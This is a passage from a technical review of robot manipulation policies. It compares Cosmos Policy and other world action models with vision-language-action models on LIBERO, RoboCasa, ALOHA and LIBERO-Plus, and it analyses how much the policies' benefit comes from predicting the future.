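| DROID, real tasks in new places | 80.0% | 13.3% | Kapoor and colleagues |

In one real-world task, the robot had to put three blocks in a bowl. Without future prediction, it placed at least one block in 80% of attempts but never all three. It often went to objects unrelated to the instruction, or gave up on the right object after missing it once.

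These failures suggest that foresight doesn't explain the whole DROID gap. Policies that generate the future first usually also use guidance, a technique that makes the generated video follow the instruction more closely. The Fast-WAM design generates no video to guide, so some of the other design's advantage could come from following the instruction better. The training also differed, because the future-first design learned video and action in two stages, while the Fast-WAM design learned them together. Kapoor and colleagues also tried two stages for Fast-WAM and report that it did worse. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, their positions, the wording or the task itself, both designs trained the same way and the gap was smaller, at 7 points.

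Still, two groups using different tests both found that leaving out future prediction reduces performance only slightly in familiar conditions but considerably in unfamiliar ones. Fast-WAM's results are sound, but its conclusion was too broad.

*Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) offers one explanation, which fits the failure to benefit from new videos. It examined models that learn to predict but skip the prediction at run time, by erasing information about the future from the layers that the action part reads. The action depended only weakly on that information, so the video part had learned about the future but the action part made little use of it.

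### A rough future is enough

The robot may not need a finished picture of what comes next. Zhou and colleagues took the model that denoises future and action together and, without retraining it, stopped updating the future after the first of ten denoising steps. In that first step, the future frames entering the network are pure noise. On one group of LIBERO tasks, this single pass kept nearly the whole advantage. Updating the future in the other nine steps added at most 1.8 points, and in one test it made the results slightly worse.

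The noise marks where a future belongs, and the video model learned to construct one from such noise, even though the noise itself contains no useful information. When Zhou and colleagues trained a version with zeros in those places, success on the new tasks known from video fell from 97% to 10%. The benefit apparently comes from what the network computes internally while forming a prediction. They built their own policy, Simple-WAM, on this idea, running the video part once per action chunk. It scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus and took 75 milliseconds, compared with 287 for full denoising and 62 for leaving the future out.

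Kapoor and colleagues arrived at a similar design in a different way. They found that a single pass from random noise worked well on LIBERO-PRO but failed almost completely on DROID, with less than 3% success in simulation. They think the random noise may correspond to a different future from the one in the recording. If the noise would have produced a video of the gripper closing early, but the recorded action closes it late, the action network gets contradictory training signals. This hardly matters on LIBERO because its recordings are so alike, but DROID's vary a great deal.

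The proposed remedy, iWAM, trains the video model to run in both directions. For each recording, the model first works backwards from the real future to the noise that would have produced it, then runs forwards once from that noise and passes the resulting activations to the action network. At run time, it starts from random noise and doesn't generate a finished picture. iWAM reached a 93.3% success rate in the DROID simulation. On the real robot, a variant with a faster action network reached 85.0%, compared with 80.0% for the design that generates the whole future, and had about a sixth of the delay.

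*What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (2026) found that corrupting the content of the predicted frames changed the policies' actions by less than 1%, while reversing the order of the frames cut success by 6 to 11% in familiar conditions and by 24 to 32% in unfamiliar ones. The policies seem to use the predicted future mainly as a sequence of events.

### How much of this applies to Cosmos Policy?

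Fast-WAM, Simple-WAM and iWAM did not run the comparison on Cosmos Policy. All three used a video model more than twice as large, with a separate network for actions. In Cosmos Policy, actions and images pass through the same layers, so it has no weakly connected action network that could fail to use what the video model has learned. Removing future frames at run time might therefore do less harm. But Cosmos Policy learned its actions with future frames always present, so it might fail without them.

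The result on frame order applies least to Cosmos Policy, because the model predicts a single future moment and so has no sequence of frames to reverse. Any benefit from prediction must come from that moment and how it differs from the present.

The closest match is the finding that one denoising pass is enough. Kim and colleagues ran the RoboCasa version with one denoising step instead of five. Success went from 67.1% to 66.4%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the time per chunk fell from 0.61 to 0.16 seconds. Owolabi and colleagues' single-pass test on LIBERO, described earlier, gave much the same result. In a single pass, the future frames go in as almost pure noise and come out at the same time as the action, so the robot can't be using a finished prediction. But the action's tokens can attend to the future's tokens in each of the 28 blocks during the pass, so a rough prediction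 could still influence the action.

On its own benchmarks, Cosmos Policy gains little from refining its prediction. This doesn't establish whether it benefits from having future frames at all. Testing that would require retraining it with the action frames blocked from attending to the future ones, then comparing both versions in unfamiliar conditions. The DROID result is also a reason for caution about the single pass, because LIBERO's recordings are much more alike than those from hundreds of real rooms.

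### Signs of prediction in behaviour and inside the network

Mai, Zhu and Do compared seven robot policies, including Cosmos Policy, in *Beyond Task Success* (June 2026). Cosmos Policy succeeded in 98.0% of 2,000 LIBERO episodes. The researchers also recorded how the robot moved and what happened to the objects around it.

Cosmos Policy barely disturbed objects unrelated to the task. They travelled an average of 0.017 in the simulator's units of length, compared with 0.687 under π0.5, a leading VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. Cosmos Policy also moved the target object more directly than any of the other six policies. Its main weakness was that its commands jumped between action chunks, by 0.387 on average, more than for any other policy except the older VLA π0. This is consistent with a model that plans each chunk without memory of the last one.

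Mai and colleagues take Cosmos Policy's low disturbance of other objects as a sign that imagining the future at run time improves a robot's sense of space. Their results only partly support this. Fast-WAM, which skips that step, disturbed other objects about as much as π0.5, with a path length of 0.673. But VLA-JEPA, which also skips it, had a path length of 0.036, close to Cosmos Policy's. The seven models also differ in training data, size and design, any of which could explain the results.

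Skipping the prediction of the future saves computation in principle, but a particular installation can easily lose that saving. On the same graphics processor, Cosmos Policy took 956 milliseconds per chunk and π0.5 took 100, while Fast-WAM, which skips the prediction, took 1,418. That was several times what Yuan and colleagues had measured for Fast-WAM on different hardware.

Mai and colleagues examined the inside of the network with sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks that break a model's internal activations into many separate features, only a few of which are active at any time. They sorted the features into memorized ones, which respond to particular episodes or objects; reactive ones, which respond to what is happening now; and predictive ones, which carry information about later states or actions.

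| Model | How it uses the future | Predictive features, future frames | Predictive features, actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | Generates it first, then acts | 53.2% | 4.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | Generates it together with the action | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Fast-WAM | In training only | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| π0.5 | Not at all | | 0.8% |

Even in the frames where Cosmos Policy generates the future, only about 6% of features counted as predictive, and 80% counted as memorized. In the frames for actions, its share of predictive features was no higher than that of Fast-WAM, which never generates a future when it runs. If a predicted future strongly guided Cosmos Policy's actions, one would expect that share to be higher.

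The method may be too coarse to find one. Mai and colleagues labelled a sample of features by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. They call the labels weak and the evidence associative rather than causal. They also suggest that a model that generates everything together may mix information about the future with everything else, so that this information doesn't show up as separate features. A more direct test would be to switch off the predictive features while the robot works and see whether its actions get worse.

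## How well does it perform without planning?

Kim and colleagues tested direct mode on LIBERO, RoboCasa and a real ALOHA robot, which had to handle objects that are hard to simulate, such as cloth that wrinkles and a plastic bag that slips.

### LIBERO

LIBERO has one simulated arm, a Franka Emika Panda, and four suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial suite varies the scene layout, the Object suite the objects, and the Goal suite the instruction. The Long suite has tasks with several steps, such as putting both alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations. Kim and colleagues trained one network on all four suites, then ran 50 attempts per task with each of three random seeds, for a total of 6,000.

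| Suite | Cosmos Policy | CogVLA | π0.5 | Cosmos Policy on Predict2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.1% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Object | 100.0% | 98.8% | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| Goal | 98.2% | 96.6% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Long | 97.6% | 95.4% | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| Average | 98.5% | 97.4% | 96.9% | 98.3% |

CogVLA, a VLA, had the second-highest average on Kim and colleagues' list. Cosmos Policy's average of 98.5% was 1.1 points higher, which means about 40% fewer failures. Its biggest lead was on the long tasks, while both VLAs were slightly ahead on the Spatial suite. With 6,000 attempts, chance would shift Cosmos Policy's average by only about 0.2 points, and the tests by Mai and colleagues and by Owolabi and colleagues gave results within half a point of it.

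The rival models' scores are less certain. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the same scores for π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT on each suite as the Cosmos Policy paper, which suggests that both teams copied published results instead of running the models again. For the older π0, the two papers' scores differ by three points on the long tasks.

Cosmos Policy no longer holds the record on LIBERO. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (September 2026) lists QuoVLA at 99.6%, and Wang and colleagues list ABot-M0.5 at 99.4% and their own OpenWAM-α at 99.3%. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* calls the benchmark "close to saturation", which seems fair, since these three policies fail only four to seven times in a thousand. Altered versions of LIBERO separate the leading models much more clearly.

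### RoboCasa

RoboCasa uses the same type of arm in simulated kitchens. Its 24 tasks include moving food between counter and cabinet, opening doors and drawers, and operating appliances. Kim and colleagues ran 50 attempts per task, spread over five kitchens, with each of three random seeds, for 3,600 attempts in total. Every attempt involves an object that isn't in the training data, and two of the five kitchens have a style that isn't in it either.

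Cosmos Policy succeeded in 67.1% of attempts. The best earlier policies on Kim and colleagues' list, FLARE and GR00T-N1.5 with HAMLET, each reached 66.4%. FLARE learns to predict a compact summary of the future, while HAMLET gives GR00T-N1.5, Nvidia's VLA, a memory of past observations. The 0.7-point lead could be due to chance, so success rates alone don't show which of the three is best.

Cosmos Policy learned from 50 demonstrations per task, while the two rivals learned from 300. Earlier work had found that more demonstrations clearly help on RoboCasa, so matching the rivals with a sixth of the data is an achievement. However, most of the rivals' demonstrations were almost certainly machine-made, because RoboCasa supplies only 50 human demonstrations per task, plus 1,000 that a program called MimicGen generated by adapting human ones to new scenes. Using six times as much data therefore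 doesn't mean that the rivals needed six times as much human work.

UVA, the only other policy on the list trained on 50 demonstrations per task, scored 50.0%, 17 points below Cosmos Policy. UVA also predicts video and actions together but doesn't start from a pretrained video model. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the two models differ in other ways as well. Kim and colleagues trained Cosmos Policy on only the 50 human demonstrations, so it is unclear how much the generated demonstrations would have added.

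A policy that averages 67% can do much better on some tasks than on others. The policy that Li, Song and colleagues (2026) trained in *SLA* averaged 68.4% across 24 tasks. It exceeded 80% on ten of them, including turning off the microwave, which it did every time, so it averaged at most about 60% on the other fourteen.

### The newer version and the current records

Kim and colleagues report in their developer recipe that the version built on Predict2.5 scored 98.3% on LIBERO and 71.1% on RoboCasa. The small drop on LIBERO could easily be chance, but the four-point gain on RoboCasa is too large for that. They credit the gain to the newer video model's better "world modeling and generalization capabilities". That is plausible, but some of the gain may come from changes to the training. They also doubled the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and used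 a different noise schedule.

Later papers often leave this version out. Li and colleagues present SLA's 68.4% as the highest score in their comparison, and *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) says its policy, GAM, outperforms existing methods with 69.4%. Both list Cosmos Policy at 67.1% and omit the 71.1% that Nvidia had published in January. GAM also used 300 demonstrations per task.

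Other policies have since scored higher than both versions. The highest published score on the 24 tasks appears to be 80.6%, from *Z-1* (2026). Its policy learned first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, in which it practised the tasks and training strengthened the behaviour that led to success. Before reinforcement learning, it scored 67.4%, almost the same as the original Cosmos Policy. *Z-1* also lists X-WAM, another world action model, at 79.2%. In October, *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* (2026) reported 75.4% for a policy called FRED.

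In *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) added a separate network, CBST, to the Predict2.5 version of Cosmos Policy and left the policy's weights unchanged. CBST tracks the task's progress and expands the written instruction accordingly. The success rate rose by 1.3 points to 72.4%, still with 50 demonstrations per task, though a gain this small may be due to chance.

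| Policy | RoboCasa success | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Z-1, after reinforcement learning | 80.6% | *Z-1* |
| X-WAM | 79.2% | *Z-1* |
| FRED | 75.4% | *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 74.5% | *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models* |
| Cosmos Policy on Predict2.5, with CBST | 72.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
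| Cosmos Policy on Predict2.5 | 71.1% | Kim and colleagues |
| GAM | 69.4% | *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* |
| SLA | 68.4% | Li and colleagues |
| Cosmos Policy on Predict2 | 67.1% | Kim and colleagues |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the policies used different amounts of data and the same model's score can vary between papers. *Z-1* reports 59.7% for GR00T-N1.5, while Kim and colleagues report 64.1%.

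*RoboCasa365* (2026), a harder successor to RoboCasa, has 65 basic tasks and 50 kitchen layouts modelled on real homes for sale in the United States, and it adds longer tasks that combine several steps. Wang and colleagues list no score for Cosmos Policy on this benchmark. The best average they list is 57.4%, for Xiaomi-Robotics-1, whose score falls to 32.1% on combinations missing from its training data. π0.5 averages 16.9%.

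### Four tasks on a real robot

ALOHA has two ViperX 300 S arms, a camera overhead and one on each wrist. Kim and colleagues compared five policies on it, training one network per policy to handle all four tasks. Each policy made 101 attempts from the same set of starting positions. They scored the attempts stage by stage from 0 to 100, giving partial credit.

| Task | Demonstrations | Attempts | Points |
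|---|---|---|---|
| Put the named object on a plate | 80 | 30 | 50 for touching the right object, 50 for putting it on the plate |
| Fold a shirt | 15 | 20 | 10 for each of ten stages, minus 10 if part of the shirt sticks out |
| Put five candies in a bowl | 45 | 25 | 20 for each candy |
| Put a candy in a ziploc bag | 45 | 26 | 20 each for grasping the slider, grasping the bag's corner, opening the bag, grasping the candy and putting it inside |

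Partial credit gives more information per attempt than pass or fail, but the resulting score isn't a success rate. A robot that opened the bag every time and then always dropped the candy would score 80 without ever completing the task. Kim and colleagues explain this when describing the scoring, but they call the overall result of 93.6 an "average success rate" in their introduction.

The time limits don't count computation time either. A plate attempt can last up to 350 controller steps, which is 14 seconds of movement or seven action chunks. Cosmos Policy pauses before each chunk, so a full-length attempt takes nearly 21 seconds.

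Kim and colleagues compared Cosmos Policy with π0.5, π0, OpenVLA-OFT+ and Diffusion Policy. The first three are large VLAs that had already been trained on robot data, an advantage Cosmos Policy didn't have. Each was fine-tuned for 48 hours on eight H100s, the same as Cosmos Policy. Diffusion Policy, which is far smaller at about 150 million parameters, was trained from random weights for 48 hours on a single H100.

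In the same 48 hours of training, π0.5 and π0 each went through about 102 million examples, Cosmos Policy 10 million and OpenVLA-OFT+ only 3 million. Kim and colleagues observed that longer training generally improved the policies, so OpenVLA-OFT+ in particular might have done better with more time.

### Where the lead over π0.5 comes from

Cosmos Policy had the highest average, 93.6. π0.5 scored 88.6, π0 77.9, OpenVLA-OFT+ 62.0 and Diffusion Policy 33.6.

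| Task | Cosmos Policy | π0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object on plate | 100.0 | 98.3 | +1.7 |
| Shirt | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Candies in bowl | 89.6 | 95.2 | −5.6 |
| Candy in ziploc bag | 85.4 | 61.5 | +23.9 |
| Average | 93.6 | 88.6 | +5.0 |

Cosmos Policy leads π0.5 only because of the ziploc bag task. Without that task, π0.5 would be ahead by 97.7 to 96.4. Cosmos Policy, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT+ tied on the shirt task. Kim and colleagues write that Cosmos Policy outperformed all other methods in three of the four tasks, but by their own figures it won two, tied one and lost one.

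Of the 101 attempts, 34 took place in out-of-distribution (OOD) conditions, which differ from those in the demonstrations. The plate task had more varied object positions, and the shirt task had a new pink shirt or other clothes lying around. In the candy task, the candies were spread unevenly or placed differently relative to the bowl, or the bowl was smaller and orange. The ziploc bag was blue instead of pink and about three-quarters full instead of half full.

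| Task | Cosmos Policy, familiar | π0.5, familiar | Cosmos Policy, OOD | π0.5, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object on plate | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Shirt | 99.2 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Candies in bowl | 100.0 | 98.7 | 74.0 | 90.0 |
| Candy in ziploc bag | 86.0 | 56.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Average | 96.3 | 87.8 | 89.3 | 92.5 |

π0.5 leads in the OOD attempts, 92.5 to 89.3. The scoring rules make it possible to convert these percentages back into events. In the ten OOD candy attempts, Cosmos Policy put 37 of 50 candies in the bowl and π0.5 put in 45. With the blue bag, Cosmos Policy completed 25 of 30 stages and π0.5 completed 24. The OOD difference therefore comes down to eight candies in one direction and one bag stage in the other.

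Cosmos Policy's main advantage came almost entirely from attempts with the familiar pink bag. By the same conversion, it completed 31 more stages than π0.5 over all 26 bag attempts, and 30 of those came with the pink bag. The two were nearly level with the blue bag. Kim and colleagues expected the blue bag to need a firmer grip because it was fuller, but π0.5 scored 24 points higher with it than with the pink one. Either the blue bag was easier for π0.5 in some way, or six attempts were too few to give a reliable score.

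### What 101 attempts can establish

The bag result is probably not luck. Scores would vary most if every attempt earned either 0 or 100. Even then, two equally good policies would typically differ by about 12 points over 26 attempts each, and the observed gap is twice that. Real scores usually vary less because many attempts earn partial credit.

The other differences are much weaker evidence. By the same calculation, chance could account for a gap of about seven points on both the candy task, where the observed gap was 5.6, and the OOD average, where π0.5 led by 3.2. The test therefore doesn't establish that π0.5 copes better with unfamiliar conditions. It also gives no support to the hope that Cosmos Policy would cope better because it was pretrained on video.

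A perfect score over 30 attempts also doesn't prove that a robot is fully reliable. A robot that fails 5% of the time would still have about a one in five chance of succeeding in all 30.

None of these estimates account for differences between training runs. Training the same network again with the examples in a different order could produce a somewhat better or worse policy. The three seeds in the simulated tests don't measure this, because they apply to the evaluation of one trained network. More attempts with the same networks would make their scores more precise but wouldn't show how much retraining would change the ranking.

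### Why did the rivals fail?

Kim and colleagues observed that π0.5 often missed the bag's slider with its right gripper or held the left side of the bag too loosely. They also saw that OpenVLA-OFT+ often reached between two candies instead of for one of them. It scored 21.6 on that task, which is about one candy per attempt.

Their explanation for the second failure is a hypothesis. OpenVLA-OFT+ learns by L1 regression, which means it outputs a single action chunk and training reduces the absolute difference between that chunk and the demonstrated one. If half the demonstrations reach for a candy 10 centimetres to the left and half for one 10 centimetres to the right, always reaching left gives an average error of 10 centimetres (0 half the time and 20 the other half). Always reaching for the middle also gives an average error of 10, so training doesn't favour reaching for a candy over reaching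 for the empty table between them.

The scores fit this explanation. Diffusion Policy, which can represent several separate options, did worse than OpenVLA-OFT+ on the other three tasks but better on the candies, with 32.8. π0 and π0.5 generate actions by flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion, and scored 71.2 and 95.2. But OpenVLA-OFT+ had the fewest training examples of the five, and Kim and colleagues didn't test it with a different training objective.

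The paper also says that the VLAs had trouble with both the candies and the bag, and that Cosmos Policy was substantially more reliable at choosing among several possible grasps and at precise movements. For π0.5, this is true only of the bag, since π0.5 scored higher than Cosmos Policy on the candies, which tested choosing among grasps.

Kim and colleagues describe how π0.5 missed in the bag task but did not test why. They suggest that pretraining on video gives a policy a strong start without large amounts of robot data, and the bag result is consistent with that. But they did not test the version of Cosmos Policy without video pretraining on the bag, so the contribution of video pretraining is unknown for the one real task where Cosmos Policy clearly beat π0.5.

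## Does it hold up when conditions change?

A near-perfect score on standard LIBERO is weak evidence of robustness. The test scenes closely resemble the demonstrations, with the same camera position, lighting and starting pose, so a policy can do well by memorising where things usually are. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found signs of such memorisation in the VLAs they tested.

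Extra objects on the table made little difference to several of these VLAs, but moving the target object caused a large drop in success. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite without an instruction as with one. When Fei and colleagues changed the target, for example from the alphabet soup to the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

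### What LIBERO-Plus changes

The LIBERO-Plus benchmark changes seven aspects of the standard tests, one at a time:

- **Camera:** the position, angle or field of view of the fixed camera, but not of the wrist camera.
- **Starting pose:** the arm's pose at the beginning of the attempt.
- **Wording:** a longer or more complicated version of the instruction.
- **Light:** brightness, direction, colour and shadows.
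- **Background:** the textures and materials of the table and the scene.
- **Noise:** blur and other distortions of the camera images.
- **Layout:** extra objects, a different position for the target object, or both.

In one study, policies trained on standard LIBERO attempted 10,030 altered versions of its tasks. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% on the standard tests to 59.7% with a different camera view and 37.2% with a different starting pose. A version without a wrist camera succeeded only 16.8% of the time when the fixed camera moved. The study predates Cosmos Policy, which also uses a wrist camera on LIBERO.

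### Two outside tests of Cosmos Policy

In *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues ran the released LIBERO version of Cosmos Policy on LIBERO-Plus in March 2026. It succeeded in 82.2% of attempts, compared with 98.5% on standard LIBERO. π0.5 scored lower than Cosmos Policy on standard LIBERO but higher on LIBERO-Plus, at 85.7%.

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, September 2026) reported a similar result. Cosmos Policy averaged 80.47% and π0.5 averaged 85.31%, the highest of the six policies tested. These averages leave out the wording tests. The table gives the results for each change, and the averages at the bottom include all seven.

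| Change | Cosmos Policy, Zhang and colleagues | π0.5, Zhang and colleagues | Cosmos Policy, IndustrialVLA-Bench | π0.5, IndustrialVLA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.8% | 75.4% | 72.7% | 70.6% |
| Starting pose | 63.3% | 77.5% | 52.6% | 75.1% |
| Wording | 81.7% | 85.6% | 89.1% | 86.0% |
| Light | 96.5% | 96.9% | 98.5% | 96.8% |
| Background | 88.9% | 94.6% | 84.9% | 95.8% |
| Noise | 92.7% | 89.7% | 90.2% | 87.1% |
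| Layout | 82.2% | 85.7% | 84.0% | 86.5% |
| Simple average | 83.0% | 86.5% | 81.7% | 85.4% |

π0.5 leads by 3.5 points in one test and 3.7 in the other. Wang, Rao and colleagues mark their Cosmos Policy run as "pending verification", so they treat its scores as provisional and exclude them from strict rankings. The label means that the run has not yet passed their checklist, which covers matters such as logs, the exact model files and any changes to the test software. They don't report a specific fault in the run.

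The two groups' results agree closely on the overall gap, which is reassuring, but their scores for the same policy differ by almost 11 points on the starting pose. If the 10,030 tests are split roughly equally among the seven changes, chance would typically account for only about two points of that difference. The two groups probably ran the model differently.

Such differences can be large. Zhang and colleagues list two scores for the older VLA π0, 53.6% from the LIBERO-Plus researchers and 69.4% from their own run. In the camera tests alone, the two scores were 13.8% and 61.0%. A lead of three or four points on this benchmark is therefore less reliable than it would seem from the thousands of attempts behind it.

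IndustrialVLA-Bench also shows that standard LIBERO scores are a poor guide to robustness. The six policies it tested scored within 1.6 points of one another on standard LIBERO, but their scores spanned 14.6 points on LIBERO-Plus. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored highest on standard LIBERO and second-lowest on LIBERO-Plus.

### Which changes hurt most?

Cosmos Policy did worst in both tests when the starting pose changed, and this condition accounts for most of π0.5's lead. Without it, the gap between the two models' simple averages shrinks from 3.5 to 1.7 points in the March test and from 3.7 to 0.6 in IndustrialVLA-Bench.

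One possible reason is that Cosmos Policy depends heavily on the current joint readings, as Owolabi and colleagues found when they removed the frame containing them. An unusual starting pose gives the network joint readings and a wrist image that it rarely or never received at the start of a demonstration. π0.5 had trained on many other robot recordings before LIBERO, which may have made it less dependent on one starting pose. But a different starting pose still cut π0.5's success from 78.4% to 27.6% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a benchmark for two-armed robots that Zhang and colleagues built with the same seven kinds of change.

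Camera changes were the second-hardest kind of change for Cosmos Policy, lowering its score by 22.7 points to 75.8%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pretraining on video helps little when the geometry of the scene changes. Yet Cosmos Policy had the highest camera score of the twelve models in their LIBERO-Plus comparison, and only π0.5 and π0-FAST, a variant of π0, lost fewer points.

It also had the highest score for noisy images. Zhang and colleagues found that the future images it predicted stayed accurate under noise and unusual lighting, but had badly distorted shapes and inconsistent colours with some unfamiliar backgrounds. The researchers expect such errors to lead to worse actions. But in direct mode the robot doesn't act on the finished image, so the distorted images and the worse actions may both result from an error in how the network represents the scene.

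Cosmos Policy's results are mixed when instructions are reworded. In IndustrialVLA-Bench, it came second of six models on the LIBERO-Plus wording tests, with 89.1%. It came fifth on LIBERO-Para, a separate set of 4,092 tests that rephrase the instruction without changing the task. It scored 70.5% there, down from 97.6% on standard LIBERO. The best model on LIBERO-Para, UnifoLM-VLA-0, scored 82.2%, while π0.5 scored 71.3% and Fast-WAM 51.2%.

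The drop at least suggests that Cosmos Policy uses the instruction, since a policy that ignored it would have been unaffected. But the model depends too much on the exact phrasing. Until someone trains it on more varied instructions, an operator should use the wording from the demonstrations.

### Do video-based policies generalise better?

Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* argues that video-based models hold up when conditions change. The argument is that objects fall and slide according to the same physics everywhere, so a model that has learned how scenes change can use that knowledge in new places. As evidence, Nvidia cites its own paper, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), which reports that its DreamZero model generalises more than twice as well as leading VLAs to new tasks and environments on real robots.

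LIBERO-Plus tests only part of this argument. A mug slides the same way whether the camera is on the left or the right, but the robot still has to work out where the mug is, and knowledge of physics doesn't obviously solve that problem. A benchmark with unfamiliar movements or materials would test Nvidia's claim more directly.

Zhang and colleagues partly support Nvidia's view. They argue that Cosmos Policy reached its robustness with only light fine-tuning, while π0.5 needed large and varied robot data to do slightly better. They didn't test Cosmos Policy on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, where the world action model LingBot-VA scored 74.2% and π0.5 scored 58.6%.

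However, LingBot-VA led by 13.7 points before the conditions changed and by 15.6 afterwards, so most of its lead came from being better at the original tasks. LingBot-VA was also pretrained on robot data, and in the LIBERO-Plus results listed in *Faster-WAM* (2026) it scored only 69.5%, well below π0.5's score.

In their September 2026 OpenWAM study, Wang, Huang and colleagues reach a different conclusion. They find that world action models fit familiar conditions better, VLAs handle unfamiliar ones better, and enough varied pretraining data can make up for either weakness. They describe their comparison of StarVLA, a VLA, with Fast-WAM as their cleanest. Neither model was pretrained on robot data.

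| Test | StarVLA | Fast-WAM |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 96.6% | 97.6% |
| RoboTwin, trained and tested on clean and randomised scenes | 88.3% | 91.9% |
| RoboTwin, trained and tested on clean scenes | 46.5% | 77.8% |
| RoboTwin, trained on clean scenes, tested on randomised ones | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 74.1% | 51.5% |

Fast-WAM did better in all three familiar settings. In the randomised RoboTwin scenes, both policies failed almost every time, so that result doesn't favour either. The main evidence that VLAs do better in unfamiliar conditions is therefore the 23-point gap on LIBERO-Plus.

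That gap may be much smaller. *Robust-WAM* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar score for Fast-WAM, 49.7%. But in IndustrialVLA-Bench, in a run that did pass the checklist, Fast-WAM scored about 70% with the wording tests included. Using that score, StarVLA would lead by only about four points.

Wang, Huang and colleagues suggest that predicting a long stretch of video helps a model fit its training data but lets errors build up in unfamiliar scenes. This can't explain Fast-WAM's failures, because Fast-WAM doesn't generate video when it controls the robot. Skipping the prediction may even contribute to those failures, since a version that did predict the future scored 14 points higher on LIBERO-Plus in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues described earlier.

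### Is it the video model or the robot data?

Cosmos Policy scored eight points higher than StarVLA on LIBERO-Plus, though neither was pretrained on robot data. This is a counterexample to the idea that VLAs do better in unfamiliar conditions. Wang, Huang and colleagues include Cosmos Policy in their comparison and report the same figures for it as the March study. The table shows some of their results. Its RoboTwin column gives success in randomised scenes after training only on clean ones.

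| Model | Type | Pretrained on robot data | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarVLA | VLA | No | 74.1% | 3.2% |
| Fast-WAM | WAM | No | 51.5% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos Policy | WAM | No | 82.2% | Not listed |
| ImageWAM | WAM | No | 83.1% | Not listed |
| π0.5 | VLA | Yes | 84.4% | 46.0% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | VLA | Yes | 89.0% | 69.4% |
| OpenWAM-α | WAM | Yes | 69.2% | 48.7% |
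| ABot-M0.5 | WAM | Yes | 83.4% | Not listed |

On RoboTwin, robot data seems to matter far more than the type of model. The VLA and the world action model trained without it both scored under 4%, while π0.5 and OpenWAM-α, which were trained with it, both scored in the high forties. OpenWAM-α uses the same five-billion-parameter video model as Fast-WAM, but was pretrained on about 6,400 hours of recordings of robots and of people working with their hands.

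A more controlled experiment by Wang, Huang and colleagues supports this. They changed only the pretraining data, keeping the video model, network design and training budget fixed. One version had no pretraining, and one used 600 hours of robot recordings. The other two used 250 hours of robot recordings and 350 hours of first-person video of people, one in sequence and the other together. They then trained all four on the same clean RoboTwin scenes. Pretraining helped modestly in clean scenes but a great deal in randomised ones, where the two versions with human video did best.

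Nvidia compared two policies built from its newer Cosmos 3 model with the same recipe, data and computing power. One started from a version of the model that had already trained on actions from several domains, and it scored 36.8% on the RoboLab benchmark. The other scored 28.1%. The difference measures the benefit of the earlier action training, although Nvidia presents it as evidence for the architecture. The test didn't compare a video model with one pretrained on captioned images.

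It is less clear that robot data matters on LIBERO-Plus. Cosmos Policy and ImageWAM do well without it, while OpenWAM-α does badly with it, especially when the camera moves (33.8%) or the images are noisy (39.8%). Wang, Huang and colleagues attribute OpenWAM-α's poor results to a shortage of varied single-arm recordings in its pretraining and to its prediction of detailed video.

*StarVLA-α* (2026) also suggests that VLAs may not need extra robot data to become robust. It reports that a simple VLA trained only on standard LIBERO outperformed the earlier models in its LIBERO-Plus comparison.

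It is still unclear why Cosmos Policy does so much better than Fast-WAM, since both start from video models. Yan and colleagues argue that video models are fragile because their compressors learn to reproduce every pixel, including texture and lighting that don't matter for the task. They trained the action part of several world action models to predict a summary of the future scene that is less sensitive to such details. This raised Fast-WAM's score on LIBERO-Plus from 49.7% to 58.9%, and that of another model, GE-Act, from 78.0% to 80.9%. But Cosmos Policy also uses a compressor trained on pixels, and it handles changes in light and noise better than any other kind of change.

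The number of predicted images may matter too. Wang, Huang and colleagues think ImageWAM is robust because it predicts a single future image, so errors can't build up from one frame to the next. Cosmos Policy also predicts a single future moment, so the same explanation could apply. *Faster-WAM* attributes better generalisation to putting more of a policy's capacity in the video model and less in a separate action network. This could apply too, since Cosmos Policy has no separate action network. Nobody has tested either explanation by changing only the relevant feature of Cosmos Policy.

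Results on real robots don't settle the dispute either. π0.5 was slightly ahead of Cosmos Policy in Kim and colleagues' 34 out-of-distribution (OOD) attempts, but that is too few to establish a difference. OpenWAM-α did better than π0.5 on a robot with human-like hands, although OpenWAM-α had never trained on that robot before fine-tuning. When Wang, Huang and colleagues changed the objects, layout, lighting or background in two of the tasks, stacking discs and collecting shuttlecocks, OpenWAM-α placed 47 of 87 objects correctly and π0.5 placed 29 of 84. Both models were pretrained extensively on robot data, but on different datasets, so the gap can't be attributed to the video model alone.

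## How does it plan before acting?

Cosmos Policy learns to predict future images and values during its ordinary training, but those predictions were not good enough for choosing between action chunks. To make them good enough, Kim and colleagues had to train the network further on recordings of robots that often failed.

### What a network learns from success alone

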